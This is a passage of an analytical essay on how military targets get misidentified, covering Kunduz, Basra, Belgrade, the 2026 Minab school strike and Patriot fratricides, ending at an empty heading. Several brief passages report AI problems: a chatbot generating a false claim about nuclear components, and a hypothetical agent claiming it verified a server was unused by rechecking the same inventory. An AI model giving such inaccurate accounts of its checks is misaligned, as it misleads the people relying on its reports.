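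These consultations could not settle which building the crew was looking at. *Aircrew Had Doubts in Kunduz Airstrike; Ground Team Said 'Engage'* (2016) explains that the crew could see the hospital but the controller could not see the target. The crew asked several times for confirmation. The controller's replies could be accurate for the compound while the crew applied them to the hospital, so repeating the questions in the same terms would not have resolved the confusion.

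Comparing coordinates could have shown that the crew was targeting the wrong building. The crew had the coordinates it had received for the compound and those of the building it was about to attack, which were about 400 metres apart. According to Time, the crew sent the hospital's coordinates to its headquarters at Bagram Airfield one minute before firing. MSF had told US officials exactly where the hospital was, and the military had entered the location correctly in its no-strike list. Headquarters had access to that list but did not notice the match. The gunship had taken off without the list, and an electronics failure during the flight prevented the crew from sending video or exchanging electronic messages.

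The confusion lasted well into the attack. The crew opened fire at about 2:08 a.m., and from about 2:19 MSF staff were telling US officials that their hospital was under fire. CENTCOM says it was unclear at first who was attacking the hospital. The ground commander believed the gunship was firing at the compound, so a report about a hospital seemed to be about a different attack. The commander eventually realised that the gunship was firing at the hospital and stopped the attack at about 2:38, about 19 minutes after MSF's first calls. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Leadership Failures at Many Levels*, the crew had watched the hospital for 68 minutes and fired 211 rounds, and 42 people died.

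The exact wording of the description matters for judging how carelessly the crew matched it to the hospital. When Central Command released its investigation in April 2016, Doctors Without Borders was still asking what the Afghan forces had said and how their description had matched the hospital. If the description was vague, that would point to a failure by the sender. More of the blame would fall on the crew if it was detailed and the hospital plainly did not fit it.

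Finding the right building would not have made the attack lawful either. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the investigators concluded it was unreasonable to believe that either the hospital or the intended compound was a lawful military objective, so the decision to attack was flawed before the designation failed.

### Hotspots without a grid reference

On 25 March 2003, a British Challenger 2 tank of the 2nd Royal Tank Regiment was on the eastern side of a canal on the outskirts of Basra, in southern Iraq. Its commander saw small patches of heat to the north-west, took them for enemy soldiers, reported them by radio and got permission to fire. The high-explosive round landed near two other Challenger 2 tanks, from the Queen's Royal Lancers, and injured several of their crew. A few minutes later, the first crew saw one of those tanks reversing, mistook it for an enemy vehicle and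 fired again. The second round hit the other tank and killed two soldiers.

The British board of inquiry found that only the last radio report included grid references, which led to what the board called a critical misunderstanding of where the supposed enemy was. The tank commander was referring to particular spots in the sight, but people listening on the radio had to work out from the report where those spots were on the ground and whether any friendly troops were there.

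A direction is useful only to a listener who knows where it is measured from and how accurate it is. In an invented example, a crew reports something 1,500 metres to the north-west. If "north-west" means one of eight compass directions, it covers 45 degrees, an arc nearly 1,200 metres long at that distance. Even an exact bearing would mislead if the instruments were badly aligned. A 10-degree error would move the reported point about 260 metres, which may put it on the other side of a canal.

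In the Basra case, the board found errors in the orientation of the tank's map, in the indicator that shows where the gun is pointing and in the laser range finder. It concluded that accurate plotting would have shown that the hotspots were on the friendly side of the canal. A grid reference would have helped because the crew would have had to plot the position to obtain it, and others would have known where the crew was aiming. However, a grid reference based on the faulty readings could have been precise and still wrong.

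The soldiers also lacked a shared understanding of the ground. A dam appeared on the 1:50,000 maps but not on the 1:100,000 maps or the available aerial photographs, and the brigade staff did not know about it when they planned the operation. The board thought the staff could have used it as a landmark to make their orders clearer. Officers had not properly briefed the troops on the boundaries between units or on changes to them. The company headquarters had also been split up, which made it harder to keep track. The board criticised a general lack of "inquisitiveness" as well, because nobody asked the battlegroup or company headquarters to clarify where the neighbouring units were.

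The missing grid references explain the first shot better than the second. By the second shot, the crew was looking directly at a vehicle and misjudged whose it was, without properly completing the identification procedure. The first mistake probably still contributed, because a crew that has just fired at what it believes are enemy soldiers will tend to take whatever moves there next for an enemy.

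### How the four failures differ

Similar failures occur in computing, where they are easier to separate because one can say exactly what a name refers to at each moment.

The Vincennes crew relied on a **reused label**. Operating systems also reuse labels. They give every running program a number and may later give that number to another program. If someone writes down a program's number and uses it an hour later to shut the program down, the command may shut down a different one without any error message. This mistake can happen only if the label has left the old object and been attached to a new one. If 4474 had been vacant, the operator would have found no aircraft under that number, and somebody would probably have asked why. The usual remedy in computing is a permanent identifier that the system never gives to anything else. Aegis had an internal number that at least stayed with the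 airliner throughout, but the crew could not use it.

The GPS receiver's default changed silently, if the reports are right. The same can happen with computer commands, many of which act on the current folder unless the user names another one. After a restart, the current folder may be the user's home folder instead of the one they were working in. A command to delete everything in the current folder is still unambiguous, but it now deletes the wrong files. The error occurs because the user left the machine to fill in the location, not because someone gave an old name to a new object, as happened with 4474. Writing out the folder's full location removes the dependence on the default. Using the controller's recorded coordinates could have done the same for the GPS receiver.

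The gunship crew at Kunduz relied on a description that fit more than one building. A similar error can occur when a program cannot find a file at its stated location, searches for a similar name and opens the first result. Counting the results may reveal the problem before anyone acts, because two plausible matches are a reason to ask which one was meant. The count is reliable only if the search covers the right area. A crew that looks only at buildings near the wrong field may find a single good match and feel confident. The Kunduz crew had more warning than that, because the sensor operator had proposed a second building.

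The radio reports at Basra lacked **a frame of reference**. A computer record that gives a time as 09:00 without a time zone has the same defect, because readers in London and Tehran will each assume their own. Histories of the Vincennes have this problem too. Dotterway puts the airliner's take-off at 10:17 and Cox puts it at 9:47, apparently because they use clocks half an hour apart. More detail about the object does not fix this. The tank commander could have described the hotspots' size, number and movement without telling anyone which side of the canal they were on.

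More precise wording would therefore have helped in only some of these cases. A fuller description might have ruled out the hospital, and a grid reference could have located the hotspots, but the number 4474 and the coordinates sent to the B-52 were already exact. A wrong designation can be more dangerous when it is exact than when it is vague, because the receiver has no reason to hesitate.

Repeating the words back to the sender, a safeguard discussed later, would not have exposed the error in any of these cases if the sender had compared only the words. Rogers would have heard "4474" and agreed. The controller would have heard the same digits as on the GPS screen. A second fact about the object, obtained in another way, could have exposed the errors, such as the distance to the aircraft, the position already recorded, the coordinates of the building in the gunsight or the side of the canal.

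Even with a second fact of this kind, people may still have a false belief about what the object is. If the operator on the Vincennes had looked up track 4131, the crew would have had the right aircraft but still seen an F-14 label on the screen. Out-of-date target files can leave people with the same kind of false belief.

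## Target records that were out of date

If an analyst correctly records a building as a barracks and the army later moves out, the description becomes false even though the coordinates are still right and nobody has misheard a number or misread a screen.

The main recent case is the US strike on the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, southern Iran, on 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran. In the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, the first error was a wrong location, and reviewers then missed it because their records were out of date.

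### How a school stayed on file as a military site

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), citing a provincial governor, reports that the strike on the school happened at about 10:45 a.m., around an hour after the bombing of Iran began. Human Rights Watch (2026) judged that the school was hit by accurate guided munitions rather than stray weapons, so the missiles probably landed where they were aimed.

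What outsiders know about the planning comes mostly from officials who spoke to reporters anonymously. Bloomberg published reports based on such sources in June and September 2026. Torpey (2026), in *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike*, summarises them, and Newser relays what the *Washington Post* saw in satellite images. Together they give this history:

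| Date | At the site | In the US target database |
|---|---|---|
| Before the mid-2010s | The building is part of a naval compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces | A military site, which is correct |
| By 2015 (the *Post*) or 2017 (Bloomberg) | Walls separate the school from the base | No change |
| 2018 | A satellite image shows painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings | No change |
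| 2019 | An analyst notices changes and records them in a separate system | No change |
| 28 February 2026 | Missiles hit the school | Still a military site |

The analyst's note was the clearest missed chance to correct the file. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* explains that the analyst used a digital tool with no link to the official database the military uses to develop targets. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the entry. The database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s, and people still enter much of its data by hand. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule.

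It is unclear whether the analyst explicitly said the site was a school. The Decoder's headline mentions a note saying so, but the article says only that the analyst flagged changes, and Torpey refers to "remarks". If the note described new walls and a new entrance, a link between the two systems would have given planners a clue, but someone would still have had to work out what the changes meant. The analyst may also have lacked the authority to change the official entry.

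The age of the images may not be enough to explain the error. According to The Decoder, the *New York Times* reported that the military had used seven-year-old images, which would date them to about 2019, when the walls and the playground were already there. Unless the images were older or much less sharp than the commercial ones, they should have shown signs of a school. If they did, either someone misread them or nobody looked at them again to check what the building was.

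Planners apparently had warnings too. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* recounts that, according to three sources who spoke to CNN, staff ignored repeated warnings for the sake of "expediency" when told to re-verify old intelligence. The platform they used to develop targets contained alerts about the need to re-verify. US doctrine offers an optional step called target vetting, in which staff check whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. US Central Command, which ran the campaign, reviewed its targets before the war, but The Decoder could not establish whether it used this step. A former senior intelligence official called it unthinkable to skip vetting on the first day of a new campaign.

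The Pentagon had few people left whose job was to look for civilians. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) reports that it had hired about 166 people under a 2022 plan to reduce civilian harm. Torpey reports that fewer than 20 remained, and that Central Command's group had shrunk from ten people to one. None of them reviewed the Minab site before the launch. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and Bloomberg's sources said this pace left less time to confirm each one.

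The school was easy to find for anyone looking for it. It had its own website, and *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*, a Reuters investigation published by The Business Standard, traced its online activity over several years. A planner who believed the site was a naval facility had no reason to search for a school by name, but could have found it by looking up the coordinates on Google Maps, where it also appeared.

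In an early report, people familiar with the operation told the *Post* that the military had categorised the building as a factory and may have confused it with an arms depot nearby. If planners meant to strike the depot but gave the school's coordinates, they hit the wrong building, as the gunship crew did at Kunduz. Later accounts from officials involved in the inquiry suggest instead that planners meant to strike the school building but relied on an outdated description of it, though the inquiry's findings are not public.

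The US government has never formally accepted responsibility. Some Pentagon personnel knew within hours that US forces had hit the school, according to Torpey. In March, the *New York Times* reported that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, later testified that the incident "correlated" with a US attack, while President Trump said he did not think it was American. Bloomberg reported in October that senior officials planned to withhold the findings until after the midterm elections on 3 November. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the Pentagon had still not released them on 26 November. A United Nations fact-finding mission had meanwhile found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, and that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the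 target.

### The number of dead

Counts of the dead range from 156 to 182. O'Connor gives the lowest, 156 civilians, including 120 children. The UN mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Airwars (2026), a group that tracks civilian harm, counted at least 157 dead and at least 95 wounded, and includes a pharmacy next to the school. The Independent's *Old intelligence and AI?* (2026) attributes the figure of at least 175, which many newspapers printed in March, to Iran's ambassador to the UN. Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 teachers dead, a total of 182.

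A separate UN communication in July cited information that at least 168 *people* had died. The same number has been given for the children alone and for everyone killed, and one version may be a misreport of the other. In July there was still no complete list of the dead, according to 95.5 WSB's *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (2026), an Associated Press report. About 157 seems the best estimate for now because the UN mission and Airwars agree on it, though their agreement is weaker evidence if both relied on the same lists.

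### The dispute over AI's part

The dispute is about the Maven Smart System, a platform made by the software company Palantir. The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, described its use in Iran at a company conference in March. According to Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Stanley said that Maven combined radar signals, satellite and drone images and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield. It also identified the unit best placed to strike a target and generated plans of attack for that unit. GZERO Media (2026) quotes figures from the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson that Maven has more than 179 data feeds and that its capacity rose from about 1,000 targets a day to 5,000 after the military added language models. These figures don't show how anyone handled the school.

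In March, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cited former officers and people familiar with the campaign who blamed human analysts. The compound would have been a "deliberate" target, which planners choose in advance, and it had probably been on a list that the military compiled over decades. Military lawyers examine that list, and human reviewers look at each target again in the last day or two before a strike. If the reviewers notice something odd, they normally ask for a computer-vision check that compares images taken at different times, but it was unclear whether anyone had asked for one here. Albergotti's sources thought AI would probably not have made this mistake, since it could have taken in the public information that the analysts missed.

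By September, officials involved in the Pentagon's review were giving Bloomberg an account with a different emphasis. They said staff had fed the Minab site into Maven with other candidates, and that the system returned it as a recommended target for the first day. Work on target lists that once took hours now took minutes. Some Central Command personnel relied too heavily on the system. Some expected it to flag stale records or contradictions in the intelligence, though it is not clear why. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying gaps in the intelligence, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

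The two accounts are mostly compatible, since Albergotti's sources were explaining where the false description came from and Bloomberg's were explaining why nobody caught it. Analysts may have left a false entry in the database for years, and planners may then have taken Maven's recommendation as a sign that the entry was sound. The accounts do disagree somewhat, because Albergotti wrote that the military used AI mostly for unknown or moving targets, which fits poorly with a system that recommended a fixed site from an old list.

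Bloomberg described Maven as informing a human decision, as EconoTimes points out, and did not report that the software ordered or carried out the strike. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that a person had made the final call, but that was his own assessment. Bloomberg's sources also do not say that Maven misidentified the school as a base in an image, so how accurately it recognises objects is a separate question.

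The role of Claude, Anthropic's language model, is even less certain. The Decoder writes that Claude, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Albergotti describes a smaller role, scanning and summarising documents. Neither account shows that Claude handled the Minab file. "Suggested" could mean either finding new targets or ranking those already on a list. The blogger dolos, in *27 Years Later, Still Bombing the Wrong Targets*, argues for the second and thinks the whole compound had a single old entry in the database. That is plausible, but dolos presents it as a guess.

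AI can also introduce false claims. Torpey mentions a US special operations analyst whose chatbot generated a false claim that a Chinese-flagged ship was carrying nuclear weapon components. At Minab, however, the false claim was in the database before Maven processed it, according to every detailed account.

CNN's sources described staff who ignored alerts, while Bloomberg's described staff who trusted a system to raise alerts when it did not. Both accounts could be true if the alerts were in a different program from Maven, or if other staff saw them. The difference matters for the remedy, because a new warning feature would help only the staff who received no alerts.

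It is also unclear whether slower work would have saved the school. Without Maven, someone might have used the extra hours to check the site again. But people working at a slower pace had already reviewed the building several times without changing its entry. The evidence so far supports the view that reliance on Maven contributed to the strike, but does not show that the strike would have been avoided without it.

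### More AI checking

The military responded partly by expanding its use of AI. *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (The Yeshiva World, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to the system. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. Planners also use more publicly available information and follow stricter procedures for refreshing old targets before a strike. According to Torpey, a person familiar with the work said the new features had already caught some anomalies.

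The public information is probably the most useful of these additions, because the school's website and its place on Google Maps did not depend on the military's own files. However, Maven still cannot correct the official database. If it flags a school and nobody changes the entry, the false description will remain in the database and the warning will be recorded only in a separate system, as happened with the analyst's note in 2019.

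Larry Lewis, who studied civilian harm at the Center for Naval Analyses, told O'Connor that such harm often came from unchallenged false assumptions. He said an AI that simply copies existing military tasks could speed up that kind of error. He also thought that whether anyone checks the result afterwards mattered more than whether a person or a machine decides. It is too early to judge the changes by that standard. The new checks have caught a few anomalies, which shows they can work, but nobody has published how many false entries they miss.

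### The Chinese embassy in Belgrade

Shortly before midnight on 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American B-2 bomber dropped five satellite-guided bombs on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. They killed three Chinese journalists and injured 20 embassy staff. The intended target was the headquarters of the Federal Directorate for Supply and Procurement, which bought equipment for the Yugoslav military.

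The US government explained the error in unusual detail. The fullest account is *Pickering on Embassy Bombing* (Pickering, 1999), a senior American diplomat's explanation to the Chinese government that June. Intelligence officers had a street address for the directorate, Bulevar Umetnosti 2, but they needed coordinates for guided bombs. They checked three maps, none of which showed the building.

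An intelligence officer therefore estimated the position from house numbers on other streets:

1. The officer found three buildings with known addresses on the map: two hotels and the headquarters of the Serbian Socialist Party. All stood about a mile east of Bulevar Umetnosti.
2. The officer drew parallel lines from these buildings to Bulevar Umetnosti.
3. The officer assumed that the house numbers at both ends of each line would match, and worked out from them where number 2 should be.

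This method works only if parallel streets share one numbering system, with odd and even numbers on the same sides, and if the sequence continues where a street changes its name. Some of those assumptions were false. Soldiers use the method to find the general area of a distant point, where an error of a few hundred metres may not matter. The building the officer picked was the embassy, about 300 metres from the directorate.

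The coordinates were already wrong when staff used outdated databases to look for embassies, hospitals and other protected places near the target. The Chinese embassy had moved in 1996, but the databases still listed it at its old address, about four miles away according to *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing* (Tenet, 1999). Staff also checked a "no-hit" list of buildings that forces must not attack. This did not help them find the error, because the list was not compiled independently of the target database and had the same old address.

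George Tenet, then director of the CIA, called another of the checks circular. Reviewers at the US military's European Command compared the coordinates on the target's data sheet with those in the database. An analyst at the government's mapping agency had entered the target's coordinates into that database, so the two matched. The comparison could have caught a typing error, but it could not show that the building was the wrong one.

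Later reviewers also didn't know how the officer had found the location. The target came up at three CIA meetings, but no one questioned the method, and the file sent to the military included no caution about it. Deputy Secretary of Defense John Hamre testified in *Inadvertent Bombing of the Chinese Embassy in Belgrade, Yugoslavia, May 7, 1999* (1999) that senior officers would have questioned the location if the file had named the technique. He suggested that future files describe the method used to locate the target, with stricter standards for city office buildings than for distinctive targets such as oil refineries.

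One intelligence officer, whose job had nothing to do with targeting, remembered that the directorate was a block away and doubted the target. According to Tenet, the officer called the task force in Naples three days before the strike and found more evidence that evening, but left for training without managing to pass it on. On the day of the bombing, the officer called again and learned that the aircraft was already on its way. People on the call remembered it differently. Those in Europe said they understood that the building might not be the headquarters but was still a legitimate target belonging to the directorate. If so, they mistook a question about which building it was for a question about what the directorate used it for.

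Hamre said that this was the only one of more than 900 targets that staff had misidentified while preparing the file. That is reassuring about the system as a whole, but the count may be too low. An error that destroys an embassy is discovered within hours, but if a bomb hits the wrong half-empty office building, nobody may ever complain. The investigators had also not yet determined what caused 14 other cases of unintended damage. All of this testimony comes from the government that carried out the attack, including Tenet's statement that speculation about a deliberate bombing was unfounded.

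### Checking a claim against its own source

The outdated entry at Minab described the target, while the one in Belgrade described the building that the military was supposed to avoid. In both cases, staff could follow the procedure and confirm that the file matched the database without learning anything about the building itself. Looking up a claim in the database it came from shows only that someone copied it correctly. Adding reviewers does not help much if they all start from the same entry, as a later section shows with numbers.

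Better information existed inside the US government both times. Before Minab, it was in the analyst's note. Before Belgrade, an intelligence report from 1997 gave the embassy's correct address, but nobody entered it in the database. American officials had also visited the new embassy, and its address was in the phone book. Nobody asked these officials about the target because none of the reviewers thought an embassy was involved.

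Military databases are especially likely to miss this sort of change. Tenet explained that staff build them to catalogue targets and give little attention to other buildings. Analysts have more reason to study a new enemy headquarters than to recheck a military building that has become a school, so the school's old entry may stay in place for years.

Hamre's proposal suggests a partial remedy. Besides the method, a file could give the date when someone last confirmed what the building was. For example, "naval facility" could become "naval facility when an analyst last checked, in 2014" (an invented date). But if CNN's sources are right, the planners at Minab already knew that some of their data was old. A date would help more if an old one kept the target from going forward until someone had checked again.

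A new check of a target must also be able to reveal an error. In Belgrade, staff examined satellite images, which did not depend on the faulty databases, and saw no flags, seals or other markings on the target. But from above, an embassy without visible markings looks like any other office building, so the images would have looked much the same whether or not the officer had found the right building. At Minab, a recent image could have revealed the error by showing a playground, which naval facilities do not usually have.

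The same problem can arise when someone asks an AI agent to shut down an unused server. Suppose the user thinks the server is unused because they saw it listed that way in the company's inventory. If the agent consults the inventory, it will find the same entry and may report that it has verified the claim. Checking whether anyone has connected to the server this week would be a real check, though it could still miss a server used only once a month, for example to run the payroll.

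## Errors of automatic classification

At Minab and in Belgrade, the false information was already in a file when planners looked it up, but software can also produce a false description while processing sensor data. Automatic target recognition (ATR) software detects objects in that data and assigns them to classes, such as "truck" or "ballistic missile". Some systems use criteria that engineers have written for each class, such as a range of speeds and heights, while others learn the classes from labelled examples. The best-documented deaths from classification errors involve the written criteria in the US Army's Patriot air defence system.

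### A Tornado that fitted the criteria for a missile

Late on 22 March 2003, in the first days of the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile destroyed a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing the pilot and navigator. The jet had just begun its descent, at about 18,000 feet. The Patriot battery's computer had classed it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar signals and therefore threatens the battery.

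The fullest public account is the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the findings of the RAF's board of inquiry. The computer compared each object's flight profile and other characteristics with stored criteria, one of which was the lack of an IFF reply. The criteria were very broad because they covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide. The Tornado's flight profile met them as it began descending towards its base. The symbol on the crew's radar screen then showed an anti-radiation missile coming directly towards them.

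The board thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq. Criteria broad enough to fit every such missile in the world will also fit more aircraft than criteria written for one country's missiles.

A reply to the battery's IFF challenge would still have prevented the attack. The battery's equipment for Mode 4, an encrypted form of IFF, was working, but the Tornado did not answer. The battery had not loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted form that all coalition aircraft used in Iraq. The board suspected that the battery's isolation was partly to blame. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew had to radio battalion headquarters through a neighbouring battery and had a poorer picture of the air traffic around them.

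The Tornado's ground crew had found Mode 4 working before the engines started, and the navigator checked the switches at the proper times. Yet the board found no firm evidence that the aircraft had answered any challenge during the mission. The most likely explanation was a power failure that did not trigger a cockpit warning. The crew could follow the procedures for a failed IFF only if they knew it had failed. A power failure may also have disabled Mode 1, so it is hard to judge how much the missing codes mattered.

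According to the board, the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), an Army Research Laboratory study, gives less than ten seconds, perhaps counting from a later point. The Army had trained the crew to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training concentrated on generic threats and did little to prepare them for false alarms. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

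*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), a Pentagon news story, reports that US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the failure of the jet's transponder and said the crew had followed existing procedures. The British board agreed that the crew had complied with the rules of engagement, but it treated the IFF fault as one of eight contributory factors, which also included the criteria and the rules themselves.

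The British explanation is more useful because anyone writing the criteria could have expected some friendly aircraft's transponders not to answer. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, found that Mode 4 had performed very poorly in the war and in many earlier training exercises.

The criteria were meant to identify every anti-radiation missile, which only requires that all such missiles meet them. To justify firing, anything that meets the criteria must also be an anti-radiation missile, but a Tornado descending with a dead transponder met them too. The rules of engagement still let the crew fire at an object because it had met the criteria, so in practice anything that met them counted as an "anti-radiation missile".

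### A Navy jet classed as a ballistic missile

On 2 April 2003, eleven days after the loss of the Tornado, a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over central Iraq and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. By then, according to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), batteries kept their launchers on standby and could not fire until someone returned them to ready. Commanders had added this safeguard, apparently to get a second look at each target, but the batteries' engagement mode remained automatic.

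The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes the findings Central Command released. One battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and told the command centre, which designated its flight path as a missile track. Seconds later, another battery, closer to the front, detected the jet and concluded that a missile was heading for the battery and the unit it was defending. With each report, operators at all three posts became more confident. But both batteries used the same type of system to observe the same aircraft, so whatever misled one could have misled the other.

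According to CNA, an E-3 radar aircraft was tracking the F/A-18 and another jet flying with it, and correctly reporting both as friendly. The Patriot system was also tracking them, but it listed them as unknown and did not match its tracks to those from the E-3. It then classified the leading jet as a ballistic missile that would land inside the area it was defending.

The tactical director at the command centre gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director only wanted to prepare for a possible engagement. But with the batteries in automatic mode and a supposed missile on its way, the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The director either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode. The order was clearly worded, but its effect depended on the batteries' mode, which it did not mention.

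Accounts of this moment differ. According to the *Post*, the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. According to CNA, an operator switched the batteries to "operate" and the system fired by itself a few seconds later, which is close to Hawley's version. If the centre ordered a launch, the main error was accepting a false classification. If it ordered only readiness, there was a second error about what the order would do. In either case, checking the data could have helped. CNA found that the operator had not examined the track before giving the order and had not been monitoring the information that identified the jet as friendly.

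The reason for the false classification is also uncertain. Hawley attributes it to electromagnetic interference with the radar, while the summary Central Command released did not explain it. An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not stopping the engagement after the launch, a judgment Hawley considered hindsight. A Central Command spokeswoman told the *Post* that no disciplinary action was warranted.

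### Criteria made for a different war

Patriot did well against missiles in 2003. It engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that the Defense Science Board counted as threatening defended areas, with eight successes and one probable success. Two of the eleven engagements by US units, or 18%, were against friendly jets.

The board identified three shortfalls. The first was Mode 4's poor performance. The second was that systems such as Patriot, radar aircraft and warships did not reliably share and match their tracks, which left a battery "very much alone". The third was Patriot's largely automatic operation, which would have suited a heavy missile attack, but in 30 days the batteries faced nine missiles among some 41,000 coalition flights. The board recommended giving operators more control, with changes to the software, displays and training.

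The automatic mode was designed for even more extreme conditions. An engineer at Patriot's manufacturer told Hawley that the mode's engagement rules came from Safeguard, a system the United States deployed briefly in the 1970s to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. In a nuclear war, commanders would have accepted a high risk of error. Patriot operates lower down, where the sky is more crowded and objects are easier to confuse. When the Army introduced Patriot in the 1980s, it told crews not to use the automatic mode. That changed with the 1991 Gulf War, because ballistic missiles left people too little time to control each step of an engagement.

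Hawley found that a series of the Army's own operational tests had shown Patriot misclassifying tracks, but the developers did not fully fix the problem and crews did not learn about it in training. The developers assumed that operators would compensate for the errors, and nobody tested that assumption. After the shootdowns, the Army tested new software meant to correct many of the faults, but simulated fratricides, and the conditions that lead to them, were still all too frequent.

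The rules have since changed. According to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, an Army manual in force 17 years after the Tornado's loss allowed crews to engage aircraft, helicopters and cruise missiles only in manual mode, in which a person decides whether to fire. For ballistic and anti-radiation missiles, crews could use either mode and typically chose the automatic one.

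Requiring manual control of aircraft engagements would not necessarily have saved either jet, because the rule applies only to targets the system has classified as aircraft. Patriot had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile, so the rule permitting automatic fire would still have applied to both.

Friendly forces have continued to shoot down American jets. The cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an F/A-18 in December 2024, and Kuwaiti air defences shot down three F-15Es in March 2026 (Toropin, 2026, *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East*). It is unclear whether automatic classification played a part in either incident.

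### How a trained classifier picks an answer

Writing criteria by hand is difficult when the input is an image. Much of the published research on ATR uses synthetic aperture radar, which forms images of the ground from radar echoes and works at night and through cloud. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a classic three-stage design from 1993. The software first discards the parts of a large scene that obviously contain no target. It then examines the rest more closely to separate real targets from natural clutter. Finally, it assigns each target to a class, which may be as specific as a model of aircraft.

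Modern systems learn much of this from examples. Developers collect images, label each one with a class from a fixed list, and adjust the software until its answers mostly match the labels. They then test it on labelled images that it has not seen. A confusion matrix shows the results. Here is an invented one for 300 test images:

| True class | Answer: tank | Answer: truck | Answer: bus |
|---|---|---|---|
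| Tank | 92 | 7 | 1 |
| Truck | 8 | 85 | 7 |
| Bus | 1 | 6 | 93 |

The correct answers, on the diagonal, add up to 270, so the accuracy is 90%. Another classifier could also reach 90% while calling 20 of the 100 buses tanks, which would make it far more dangerous to bus passengers.

Every object in this table belongs to one of the three classes. In the field, the classifier may encounter something else, such as a combine harvester. If the software has no "none of these" option, it will still label the harvester a tank, a truck or a bus.

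It may also do so with high apparent confidence. Many classifiers give each class a score *s* and then turn the scores into probabilities:

P(class) = e^s / (sum of e^s over all classes)

Suppose the harvester scores 3 for truck, 1 for tank and 0 for bus. The formula gives "truck" a probability of 84%. An ordinary truck that scores 10, 8 and 7 for the same classes would also get 84%, because only the differences between the scores affect the result. The percentage is the probability that the object is a truck if it is one of these three classes, so it doesn't show that the harvester resembles a truck much less than the real truck does.

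Developers can make the software reject any object whose best score is too low. With a cut-off of 5, it would reject the harvester and accept the truck, but it would also reject some real trucks that look unusual, such as damaged or partly hidden ones. Zhou and colleagues list coping with new target categories among the requirements for an effective system.

### Why most alarms can be false

A classifier that makes few errors can still be wrong most of the time when it raises an alarm if the base rate, the share of objects in a scene that are targets, is low. Suppose a scene contains 1,000 objects, of which 20 are targets. The classifier has a sensitivity of 95% (it recognises 95% of the targets) and a specificity of 95% (it correctly dismisses 95% of everything else). On average, it would flag 19 targets and 49 other objects, so about 72% of its alarms would be false.

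- It finds 19 of the 20 targets.
- It raises a false alarm for 5% of the other 980 objects, which makes 49.
- There are 68 alarms in total, and 19 / 68 = 28% of them are right.

The arithmetic is the same as for the two compounds in the first section. The classifier is 19 times more likely to raise an alarm for a target than for another object, but the other objects outnumber the targets by 49 to 1. If 500 of the 1,000 objects in the scene were targets, the same classifier would raise 475 true alarms and 25 false ones, so 95% of its alarms would be correct.

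For 95% of the alarms in the original scene to be right, the classifier could raise only one false alarm among the 980 other objects, which requires a specificity of about 99.9%. Developers can raise the specificity by requiring stronger evidence before an alarm, but the classifier will then miss more targets. Suppose stricter settings lower the sensitivity to 80% and raise the specificity to 99%. The classifier finds 16 targets and raises about 10 false alarms, so about 62% of the alarms are right, but it misses four targets instead of one. Whether that is an improvement depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be, as with the defence of the aircraft carrier.

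Patriot's record in 2003 shows that when real targets are rare, even a low error rate can make a large share of engagements mistaken. The system made two mistaken engagements in 41,000 coalition flights, or about one in 20,000. Because there were only nine real missiles, those two mistakes made up nearly a fifth of all engagements. If Patriot had mistakenly engaged one flight in 1,000, it would have made 41 such mistakes, and 82% of its engagements would have been against friendly aircraft.

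Errors per flight is a crude measure, because many flights never came near a Patriot battery while others passed several. The Defense Science Board estimated that Patriot units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, and concluded that even very unlikely failures could therefore cause fratricide. Counting only the two mistaken engagements also leaves out any occasions when the computer misclassified an aircraft but the crew held fire.

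### How test scores hold up in new conditions

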